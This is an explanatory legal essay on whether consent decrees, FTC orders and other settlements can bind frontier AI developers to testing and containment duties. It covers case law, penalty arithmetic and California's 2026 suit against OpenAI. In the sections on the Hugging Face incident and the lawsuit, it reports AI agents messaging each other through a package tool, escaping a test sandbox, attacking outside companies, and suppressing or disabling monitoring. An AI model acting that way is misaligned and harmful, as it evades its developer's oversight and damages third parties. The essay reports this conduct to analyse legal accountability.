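# Consent Decrees and Negotiated Settlements as a Way to Govern Frontier AI Developers

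## What a consent decree is and how it binds a company

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. Typically a government sues a company, the two sides agree on what the company will do or stop doing, and a judge signs the agreement. If the company then breaks the agreement, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it or order further measures until it complies. The five largest American meatpackers accepted such a decree in 1920. Technology companies have since accepted many decrees and similar settlements over competition, privacy and security.

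It is an open question whether the same method can impose safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California and Delaware obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in 2025, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* reports. In November 2026 California sued the company for allegedly developing advanced AI without adequate safeguards, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

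### A contract and a judgment at once

*Enforcing Settlements and Consent Decrees* (Wagstaffe, 2018) quotes a definition of a consent decree as "no more than a settlement that contains an injunction". An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), a dispute over race-conscious promotions in a city fire department, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duties in a decree come from the parties' agreement, not from the statute under which the plaintiff sued. A judge may therefore enter a decree that gives the plaintiff more than the judge could have ordered after a trial.

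A court can approve a consent decree only if it has power over the dispute. The decree must fall within the general scope of the complaint, further the aims of the law the complaint is based on, and not commit the parties to breaking the law. These limits still allow a wide range of terms, which makes consent decrees interesting for governing AI. Few statutes set out how a developer must test or contain a model, but a company can accept such duties in a decree if they are close enough to the subject of the complaint.

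The contractual side of a decree can also hurt the government. The 1920 decree barred the meatpackers, including Armour, from dealing in a long list of groceries and from owning any interest in a firm that did. Some fifty years later, Greyhound, a bus company with catering and restaurant subsidiaries, bought a majority of Armour's stock. The government argued that the purchase defeated the decree's purpose of keeping meatpackers and grocers apart. In *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It reasoned that a decree is a compromise between parties who wanted opposite things, so a judge must read it "within its four corners" and not by what one side hoped to achieve. The decree's ban on Armour owning a food retailer did not cover a food retailer buying Armour. Greyhound had never been a party to the decree, and the government did not claim that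 it could punish Greyhound for contempt.

### The related instruments

Governments use at least five other kinds of agreement for similar purposes. They differ mainly in how much the government must prove after a breach before the company faces any consequences.

| Instrument | Who signs | Who approves | Who can enforce | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The plaintiff and the company | A judge | The plaintiff, in the same court | Contempt sanctions |
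| FTC consent order | The company and the Federal Trade Commission | A majority of commissioners, with a public comment period | The federal government, through a federal court | A civil penalty for each violation, and possibly an injunction |
| Settlement agreement | The parties | Nobody else, unless a court adopts it | Either party, usually in a new lawsuit | Damages or an order to perform |
| Assurance of voluntary compliance (Texas version) | The company and the attorney general | A state court | The attorney general | A head start for the state in proving a violation, with penalties of up to $10,000 each |
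| Deferred prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors | Prosecutors, with a narrow check by a judge | Prosecutors | Trial on the pending charges |
| Memorandum of understanding | The company and a government office | The signatories | The government office, if the text is binding | Whatever the text provides, or a return to the office's ordinary powers |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can issue a consent order without a judge, but only a court can penalize a company for breaching it. According to the FTC (2025), a company owes a civil penalty for each violation of a final order, and a federal district court sets the amount. The court can also issue injunctions.

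A plain settlement agreement is much weaker than a consent decree. In *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), an insurance agent and Guardian Life settled in the middle of a trial and recited the terms to the judge in chambers. The judge then signed an order dismissing the case, but the order did not mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed over the return of some files, the judge ordered the agent to comply. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge had no power to do so, because enforcing the settlement was a new contract dispute that belonged in state court unless there was a separate ground for federal jurisdiction. The judge could have enforced the settlement if the dismissal order had included one sentence adopting its terms or keeping jurisdiction over them.

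State attorneys general often accept an assurance of voluntary compliance, which some states call an assurance of discontinuance. Under the Texas statute, the company puts its promises in writing and a state court approves them, according to FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 17.58* (2024). The assurance is not an admission of a past violation, but a later breach is prima facie evidence of one, which proves the violation unless the company rebuts it. Texas used this instrument in 2024 against Pieces, a healthcare AI company that had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The consumer law behind that assurance allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million through an assurance with the student lender Earnest in July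 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, which comes from criminal law, prosecutors file charges but agree to dismiss them if the company keeps negotiated conditions for a set period. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Fokker Servs. B.V.* (2016), a company that had disclosed possible violations of US sanctions and export controls received an 18-month agreement that required continued cooperation and a substantial compliance program. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2016) points out, the charges in such cases rest on facts that the company concedes in the agreement. A company that breaks its conditions therefore goes to trial having already conceded much of the case against it. Judges have little say in the terms. According to Crowell & Moring's *Courts Can Bark But Can't Bite* (2016),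 a court may ask only whether the agreement lets the company show that it now obeys the law and is not a pretext for evading the deadlines of the Speedy Trial Act.

The legal force of a memorandum of understanding depends on its wording, because some are contracts and others only record what the parties intend. California used one for its part of the 2025 arrangement with OpenAI, while Delaware issued what Cozen O'Connor calls a Statement of No Objection.

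### What a settlement is not

Without an agreement, a government or another plaintiff has to win an injunction, which can order only what the underlying law allows. The standard example is a case from Memphis, which had a consent decree on hiring and promoting Black firefighters. When budget cuts forced layoffs, the plaintiffs won an injunction that changed the city's seniority rules to protect recent hires, over the city's objection. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1984 because the civil rights statute would have barred that relief after a trial. Two years later, in a case from Cleveland, the Court allowed a decree without deciding whether a judge could have imposed its terms, because the city had agreed to them.

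A statute binds every company that meets its definitions, without a lawsuit or the company's consent. According to Orrick (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report incidents of critical harm within 72 hours of discovering them. A safety framework is a developer's account of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level.

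A voluntary pledge involves consent but no order. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes a group led by the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The group intends to develop "basic safeguards" for the industry, but a company that ignored them would owe no penalty for that alone.

### The life of an order

An FTC case starts with an investigation that the public usually does not hear about. The agency can demand documents, testimony and written answers, and can ask a court to compel a company that refuses. If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they may issue a complaint.

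Much of the bargaining happens before then. In the meatpackers' case, the government's complaint, the companies' denial and the agreed decree all reached the court on the same day, February 27, 1920. A company that settles with the FTC signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The agency then takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. Federal antitrust decrees go through a comparable review before a judge under the Tunney Act of 1974.

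Once the order is in force, the company reports on its compliance, and under some orders an outside firm or a committee of experts checks that compliance. If the government suspects a breach, it returns to court, where the company can dispute both the facts and the meaning of the text. The court can also change a decree as circumstances change. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932) that this power is the same whether the parties agreed to the decree or litigated it.

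Orders vary widely in how long they last. The meatpackers' decree had no expiry date, and in 1971 it still stood as originally written, despite one attempt to vacate it and two to modify it. The FTC's order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, lasted about a year. The agency sued Rytr in September 2024 over a feature that could generate fake customer reviews, and in December 2024 it issued a final order barring the company from selling such a service for 20 years. On December 22, 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside. Inside Privacy reports that the commissioners now thought the alleged facts broke no law and the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

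### Why each side settles

Both sides settle because trials are slow, expensive and uncertain, and each gives up something it might have won to avoid one. The company also avoids a public finding of liability that other plaintiffs could use, and it keeps internal documents out of open court. For a frontier developer, those documents might include test results, staff warnings and technical details that competitors would like to see. According to the IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), a company that settles also tends to get milder terms than it would after losing, because the FTC has limited resources and cannot be sure of winning.

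By settling, the government can bind the company to new duties without waiting for a trial. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a case that takes several years could end in an order about models that nobody uses any longer. The government also avoids the risk that a judge rejects an untested legal theory and weakens every later case. But it gives up the public record and the precedent that a win at trial would have produced.

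Prosecutors also use settlements to avoid harming innocent employees. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, traces the growth of deferred prosecution to the case against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, in which thousands of innocent workers lost their jobs. The Justice Department's archived manual, *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, treats such agreements as a "middle ground" between dropping a case and convicting the company. Critics say the agreements let large companies buy their way out of prosecution. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* objects that prosecutors and defense lawyers negotiate the terms in private, and that the charges are usually dropped after two or three years. The objection to secrecy partly applies to civil settlements too, since outsiders may see the final text but rarely learn what the government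 gave up.

### The duties at issue for frontier developers

A settlement might impose several kinds of safety duty. One is to test, before release, whether a new model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Many developers already describe such tests in their safety frameworks, and a settlement could oblige them to run the tests.

Containment belongs on the list because testing can itself be dangerous. A model under test may have tools, passwords or an internet connection, and a developer can limit all of these and monitor how the model uses them. These measures are meant to prevent a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time. If one happens anyway, a duty to report incidents would require the developer to inform the government by a fixed deadline,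 as New York's 72-hour rule does for critical harm.

A settlement could also give a named officer, a board committee or the government the power to halt a release. Companies would probably resist this duty hardest, because a delay can lose them customers and put them behind competitors. Finally, a settlement could require outside access, which lets independent experts examine models and records and question staff, so they don't have to rely on the company's own account.

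### Five tests

Whether a negotiated settlement can impose duties like these depends on five things.

1. Is there a claim? A company settles when it has something to lose in court, and the duties it accepts must relate to the complaint. California's 2026 suit rests on alleged deception about safety and on public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).
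2. Can the duty be written? A judge will enforce the text and not the hopes behind it, so "test responsibly" is close to worthless.
3. Can compliance be seen? Somebody outside the company has to be able to tell whether it ran the tests and whether the containment held.
4. Does a breach hurt? The penalty has to outweigh what the company gains by releasing a model early or skipping a safeguard, and it has to arrive soon enough to matter.
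5. Does the order last and reach far enough? Rytr's order lasted about a year, and Greyhound was free to do what Armour could not. An AI safety order has to survive new models and new officials, and even then it binds only the developer that signed it, while its competitors carry on as before.

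## Finding a legal claim that brings a developer to settle

A company will accept safety duties if it fears that a court might impose something worse. The government therefore needs a decent chance of winning, and losing has to be worse for the company than accepting the duties. The claim also limits the settlement's terms. For example, a case about chatbots and children would be a poor basis for rules on how a developer contains its experimental models.

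California and New York have statutes on frontier developers, but no general American law forbids training or testing a dangerous model. Government lawyers mostly have to use older law: the federal ban on deceptive and unfair practices, its state equivalents, public nuisance, and the supervision of charities. Legislatures and courts developed these for other problems. Most of them work better after an accident than before one, and government lawyers have had an accident they can cite since July 2026.

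### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The tests took place in a sandbox, a test environment that should have had no internet connection. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents began sending each other messages through Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, and later used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out of the sandbox. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

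California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hostile actions in its logs between July 9 and July 13 and estimates that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test.

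*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI dates the first unexpected messages between agents to May, and in early July agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. A court is likely to judge a company more harshly for an accident it could have foreseen.

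### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said or left out something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers bought or did. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was harmed.

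Deception is therefore the easiest claim to bring before a disaster has happened. If a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor its models continuously and then runs tests without monitoring them, it has arguably deceived its customers even if nothing goes wrong. Vague assurances seldom count, because courts treat a phrase like "safety is our priority" as sales talk. Materiality may be harder to prove. A student who pays for a chatbot probably doesn't care how the company isolates its research models, but a bank that lets the company's agents into its network might care a great deal.

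A developer can also avoid deception claims by saying less, since it can't break a promise about containment that it never made. Disclosure statutes limit this option by requiring large developers to publish something, but the developers still choose most of the content.

The FTC can bring an unfairness claim regardless of what the company said. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers had stolen customers' card data from a hotel company with weak security. A federal appeals court let the FTC's unfairness claim proceed and rejected the argument that only the hackers were to blame. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another appeals court upheld a ruling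 against a website that created checks for fraudsters, although many of the victims had never used the site. Both decisions would help the FTC against a developer whose AI agents attacked people who had never used them.

The developer's best defense is probably that testing a model with its safeguards off benefits safety, because a company that leaves them on may never learn how dangerous the model is. The FTC could reply that such a test requires turning the safeguards off but can still be run in a secure sandbox.

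If the FTC wins in federal court, the judge can order the company to change its practices, but the agency can rarely collect money for a first violation. The FTC can seek such an order only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 an appeals court threw out its case against the drugmaker Shire ViroPharma because the alleged misconduct had ended years earlier. A developer that had since repaired its sandbox would make the same argument. The agency could then bring the case before its own administrative judge, who can consider past conduct, but that usually takes longer.

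### State unfair-competition law

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can use it without waiting for the federal government to act. California's Unfair Competition Law, among the broadest, covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful practice, and a practice is fraudulent if the public was only likely to be misled by it. The attorney general does not have to prove that a customer was injured or that the company acted with intent, which matters when a company says that its models acted against its wishes.

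A court can issue an injunction, order the company to pay money back, and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as one violation. California has named two OpenAI entities as defendants. If a court fined each of them the maximum for 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face as a violation, the total would be $88 million, which is still a small sum for a leading developer. Counting misleading messages to the public can produce a much larger penalty. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial court counted about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court reduced the penalty to $302 million.

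Before any harm occurs, the state has to rely mostly on the word "unfair", and California courts have used several competing tests for what it means in consumer cases. A developer can argue that nobody had told it how strong a sandbox must be. That argument is weaker if the developer wrote its own standard and then ignored it.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road, a river or the air. In California the interference must be substantial and affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state doesn't have to show a misleading statement, a customer or a sale. Nuisance therefore suits containment duties better than consumer law does, since a company's internal tests may involve no customers.

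A court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means removing the hazard or paying others to remove it. In a suit by California cities and counties, a trial court ordered three former makers of lead paint to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for cleaning up homes. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Courts in other states have been less willing to expand nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of a lawful product and overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

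The Oklahoma reasoning may not protect a developer whose own tests go wrong. The opioid maker had sold its product and no longer controlled how doctors and patients used it. OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems when they attacked Hugging Face. That looks more like a factory leaking chemicals into a river, which is a traditional kind of nuisance. OpenAI could answer that the attack affected a few companies, not the public, and that it has since fixed the problem.

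A court can also stop a nuisance that has not begun, but it generally requires proof that the harm is highly probable. Few of the most feared AI disasters would pass that test, because experts disagree widely about how likely they are. A state has a much better chance if it can point to a series of smaller escapes and argue that another will eventually follow.

### Supervision of charities

State attorneys general also oversee charities, whose directors must use assets held for a stated purpose for that purpose. An attorney general bringing a claim must show that the directors diverted the assets, enriched insiders or otherwise betrayed the purpose. A court can block a transaction, recover money or remove directors. In California a charity must also notify the attorney general before it transfers substantially all of its assets, so the state can often bargain before anything has gone wrong.

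OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the states' cooperation to restructure, so the states could win concessions without an accident or an injured person. California Attorney General Rob Bonta credits a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations" for concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

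A claim that a charity has betrayed its purpose works only against a developer with a charity in its structure, and no charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic. The claim also concerns loyalty to that purpose, not danger to outsiders. A charity devoted to safe AI might betray its purpose by testing recklessly, but its directors could reply that they made a reasonable judgment about how to pursue it, and courts usually give directors wide discretion. The state's bargaining power is greatest while the company is waiting for approval of its deal, and drops once the deal closes.

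### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. His office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

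California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes and monitored them closely, when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and denies that it was the work of a rogue AI that nobody could have stopped. He argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

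The deception claim is strongest where OpenAI made a specific promise. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for. A court could decide this by comparing the framework with the company's records, without resolving any larger dispute about how safe AI is.

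To support its nuisance claim, the state needs to show that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. The state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General also lists unauthorized access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information. In another alleged attack, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. EconoTimes reports further allegations that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May and June and made roughly 17,000 edits to a site called DseWiki.

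The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because "control" could cover anything from a minor overstep that a monitor stopped at once to another attack on an outside company. Eighty mild cases would suggest that OpenAI looks for problems and finds them, but even ten cases like the one at Hugging Face would be alarming. Bonta wants the details and alleges that OpenAI has withheld them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

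The missing records matter for a settlement as well as a trial. A state that doesn't know how the agents escaped can't tell which safeguards to demand, and it may accept terms that would not have prevented the escapes. OpenAI has a reason to settle before a court orders it to hand over the full list.

A trial could also examine when OpenAI learned of the attack. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behavior and investigated. Both accounts may be true, since a company can notice something odd without understanding it. OpenAI also writes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. This suggests that the company had a tool that could have caught the agents but wasn't using it where the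 risk was highest.

The state asks for four things, according to Headwaters Wire:

- an injunction
- abatement of the nuisance
- disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the unlawful conduct
- civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation

The injunction and the abatement order matter most for safety, because they could change how OpenAI tests its models. No specific rule on testing or containment appears in press accounts of the complaint, so the state and OpenAI could still bargain over nearly everything the two orders would require.

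OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that, according to Pusateri, OpenAI has since July published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. He also said that the company would keep working with the attorney general on standards "for the entire industry".

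The point about other labs is fair but doesn't answer the complaint, just as a factory can't defend a spill by showing that its neighbors spill too. The point could still help OpenAI argue that its conduct was reasonable. Johnson notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the whole industry works this way, a judge may hesitate to call one company's practice unreasonable, or may conclude that every company is careless.

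Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. Regulators would then lose some of their best information, and a settlement would have to require reports to replace it.

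By late November no court had ruled on the allegations. The latest public step was a November 22 newsletter in which Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No settlement talks seem to have been publicly reported, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the parties would normally keep them private.

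### The other states and the FTC

OpenAI faces similar pressure in Florida, which sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims of unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* focuses on users, especially children, whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to harm themselves or others.

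Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits with shared lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They cite the Hugging Face attack as just one example among many, though Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

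Oregon followed on November 17 with a $2.035 billion claim in Multnomah County Circuit Court. Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

Unlike a claim about future catastrophe, these cases involve people whom the product has allegedly already hurt, so they may be easier to win than California's. But a settlement of the Oregon case would most naturally cover age checks, warnings and how the chatbot handles talk of suicide. It would be hard to extend to the containment of research models. Iowa's extra count and California's suit are much better suited to that.

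The FTC's investigation covers more companies. The agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The article notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported agents escaping from tests and carrying out cyberattacks. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. It wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

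An investigation may never lead to a complaint. If the FTC brought complaints, it could seek similar consent orders from both companies at once, so neither could object that the other remained free to cut corners. However, the agency's reversal over Rytr makes the threat of a complaint less credible.

### What a developer would give up to avoid a trial

A company deciding whether to settle compares the cost of the terms with the expected cost of a trial. Suppose that a developer has a 40% chance of losing a case, that losing would cost it $3 billion, and that its defense would cost $0.1 billion either way. These numbers are invented. The expected cost of a trial is then

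0.4 × $3 billion + $0.1 billion = $1.3 billion.

If the company cares only about the average outcome, it should accept any terms that cost it up to $1.3 billion.

Suppose the government wants to delay the release of a new model by 60 days so that outside experts can test it. The company earns $17 billion a quarter, or about $11.3 billion in 60 days. If the delay puts a tenth of that revenue at risk, it costs the company about $1.1 billion. The company would narrowly prefer accepting one such delay to going to trial. Two delays would cost about $2.3 billion, so it would choose trial instead. The table uses the same invented figures to show how the result changes with the strength of the government's case.

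| Chance that the company loses | Most it would give up to settle | 60-day delays it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.7 billion | None |
| 40% | $1.3 billion | One |
| 60% | $1.9 billion | One |
| 80% | $2.5 billion | Two |

A developer facing a weak case won't agree to any delay. Even a very strong case won't get it to accept a permanent 60-day wait for every new model unless much more money is at stake. At California's rate of $2,500 per penalty, even a $3 billion loss would require 1.2 million separate penalties, which a court could reach only by counting individual users or messages.

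The example probably overstates the cost of a delay, because many customers would wait and because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. But some customers might leave for good if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime. The example also assumes that the company would lose only money if it lost at trial. If losing also brought a court-ordered delay of the same length, the expected cost of a trial would rise to about $1.75 billion, and the company would give up more to avoid it.

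It is uncertain how much a developer has to fear from an early injunction. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) suggests, based on copyright suits against AI companies, that plaintiffs can more easily obtain narrow guardrails early in a case than a broad order to stop training. Judges may be reluctant to regulate a new industry before they have heard the full case. A safety lawsuit with evidence of actual attacks might go differently, but a state would be unwise to count on that.

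At least eleven states are suing OpenAI, so if it settled with one, it would still have to defend the other cases. It might also worry that the next attorney general would treat every concession as a starting point. So it would give up more for a joint settlement. State attorneys general reached a settlement with Meta in August 2026 over claims that Bernard and Hendrix compare to those against OpenAI.

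Safeguards that the company already plans to install are the easiest terms to obtain. In its technical report, OpenAI commits to tighter network controls, regular automated security tests, better monitoring of its research systems and a central process for responding to incidents. The company would have spent that money anyway, so a promise to a court would add little burden beyond the risk of punishment for falling short. Even a state with a moderate case could probably get OpenAI to sign such a promise, and could then hold the company to its plan after public attention has moved on.

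## Writing safety duties that a court can enforce

The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes "research-wide network and access protections". If OpenAI signed a decree in those words, California would struggle to enforce it, because a judge could not tell how strong the protections had to be and the company could cite almost any firewall as proof that it had complied.

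### The specificity rule

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to every injunction a federal court issues, including one in a consent decree. The judge must give reasons for the order, state its terms specifically, and describe "in reasonable detail" what the defendant must do or stop doing. The judge must put that description in the order itself, not refer to the complaint or another document for it.

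A court can fine people for disobeying an injunction, so they need to know beforehand what would count as disobedience. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), which requires injunctions to be specific, guards against contempt findings based on "a decree too vague to be understood".

The standard of proof also makes enforcement harder for the government. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (1997), the government must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company violated a "clear and unambiguous" term, and the judge must resolve any ambiguity in the company's favor. A company therefore has good reason to welcome vague wording in a negotiation.

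A court order can be too vague to enforce even when it uses ordinary words. A trial judge told Stephen F. Austin State University to "preserve" its women's beach volleyball, bowling and golf teams, and all its other women's varsity teams, while a lawsuit was pending. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not specific enough. Under that wording, a university might keep a team on its books but cut the coaches and the travel budget. Safety duties to "contain" or "mitigate" a risk would be considerably less clear than a duty to "preserve" a team.

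Rule 65(d) doesn't apply in state court, where California sued OpenAI, but judges there also refuse to punish a company for violating an order that didn't give it fair notice of its duties.

The rule also lists who must obey an injunction once they have notice of it: the parties, their officers, agents and employees, and anyone who actively helps them. "Agents" here means people and firms, so a contractor that runs tests for a developer could be held in contempt. Because an AI agent could not be, the decree has to make the company responsible for what its software does.

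### LabMD and the word "reasonable"

LabMD was a small medical testing company. LimeWire, a file-sharing program that was on its billing manager's computer against company policy, exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers and codes for medical tests. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up an information security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

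In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD because no judge could enforce it. The court assumed without deciding that LabMD's poor security had been an unfair practice.

The court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order. The agency tells a judge that LabMD's program is not reasonably designed because it lacks some safeguard, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The order doesn't mention x, so the judge can't find a clear violation. If the judge orders LabMD to install x anyway, the FTC may come back to demand "y" and then "z", until the judge is running the company on the agency's behalf.

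The opinion also describes an order that a court could have enforced, in which the FTC required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. A judge could check compliance by having someone try to install one. But LabMD could have fully complied and still lost the same data when somebody stole a laptop.

A company that signs a consent order can't challenge it as LabMD did. But if the agency later seeks a penalty for a breach, a judge must still decide what "reasonably designed" required, and the two experts will give the same conflicting testimony. The Eleventh Circuit held that civil penalties and contempt require the same specificity in an order.

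The FTC changed its orders after the ruling. Smith (2020), in *New and improved FTC data security orders*, describes seven orders from 2019 against companies including Equifax and the router maker D-Link. Smith, who then headed the agency's consumer protection bureau, writes that the orders still require a comprehensive security program but add safeguards against the specific problems in each complaint. These safeguards include encryption, access controls, yearly staff training and a system for installing software updates. A senior officer must also certify compliance to the FTC every year.

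These orders are easier to enforce, but they cover only problems that someone has already noticed. Everything else still depends on the general duty, which the LabMD ruling undermined. This is a serious limit for AI, because before the summer of 2026 hardly anyone would have thought to write a rule against agents using a package library as a message board.

### Microsoft's exception for "integrated products"

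Microsoft's 1995 decree contained a specific ban and an undefined exception. The dispute began in 1993, when the software company Novell complained to European competition officials that Microsoft was using its Windows interface to push the underlying operating system, MS-DOS, onto computer makers. Microsoft, the Justice Department and the European officials reached a deal in July 1994, and a US judge entered the decree the following year.

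The decree barred Microsoft from licensing an operating system on the condition that the computer maker also license any "other product". The same sentence added that this did not prohibit Microsoft "from developing integrated products". According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (1998), Microsoft had first claimed a right to develop integrated products "that provide technological benefits to end users". It later withdrew that last phrase, which it thought vague and subjective, and assured the government that the change was not substantive.

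Microsoft then built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows 95 and required computer makers to take both. In October 1997 the Justice Department asked the court to hold the company in contempt and fine it $1 million a day. Microsoft cited a dictionary that defined "integrated" as little more than combined or united. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson declined to hold the company in contempt because he found this reading plausible.

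But Jackson doubted this reading. Microsoft's lawyer had conceded that the company could not simply declare Word and Excel to be part of Windows, and Jackson could not see how the browser was different. He issued a preliminary injunction that stopped Microsoft from forcing the browser on computer makers while the case continued.

Even the injunction achieved little. The two sides agreed that Microsoft could comply by letting computer makers hide the browser's icon. The code stayed on the machine, and four lines of programming could bring the browser back.

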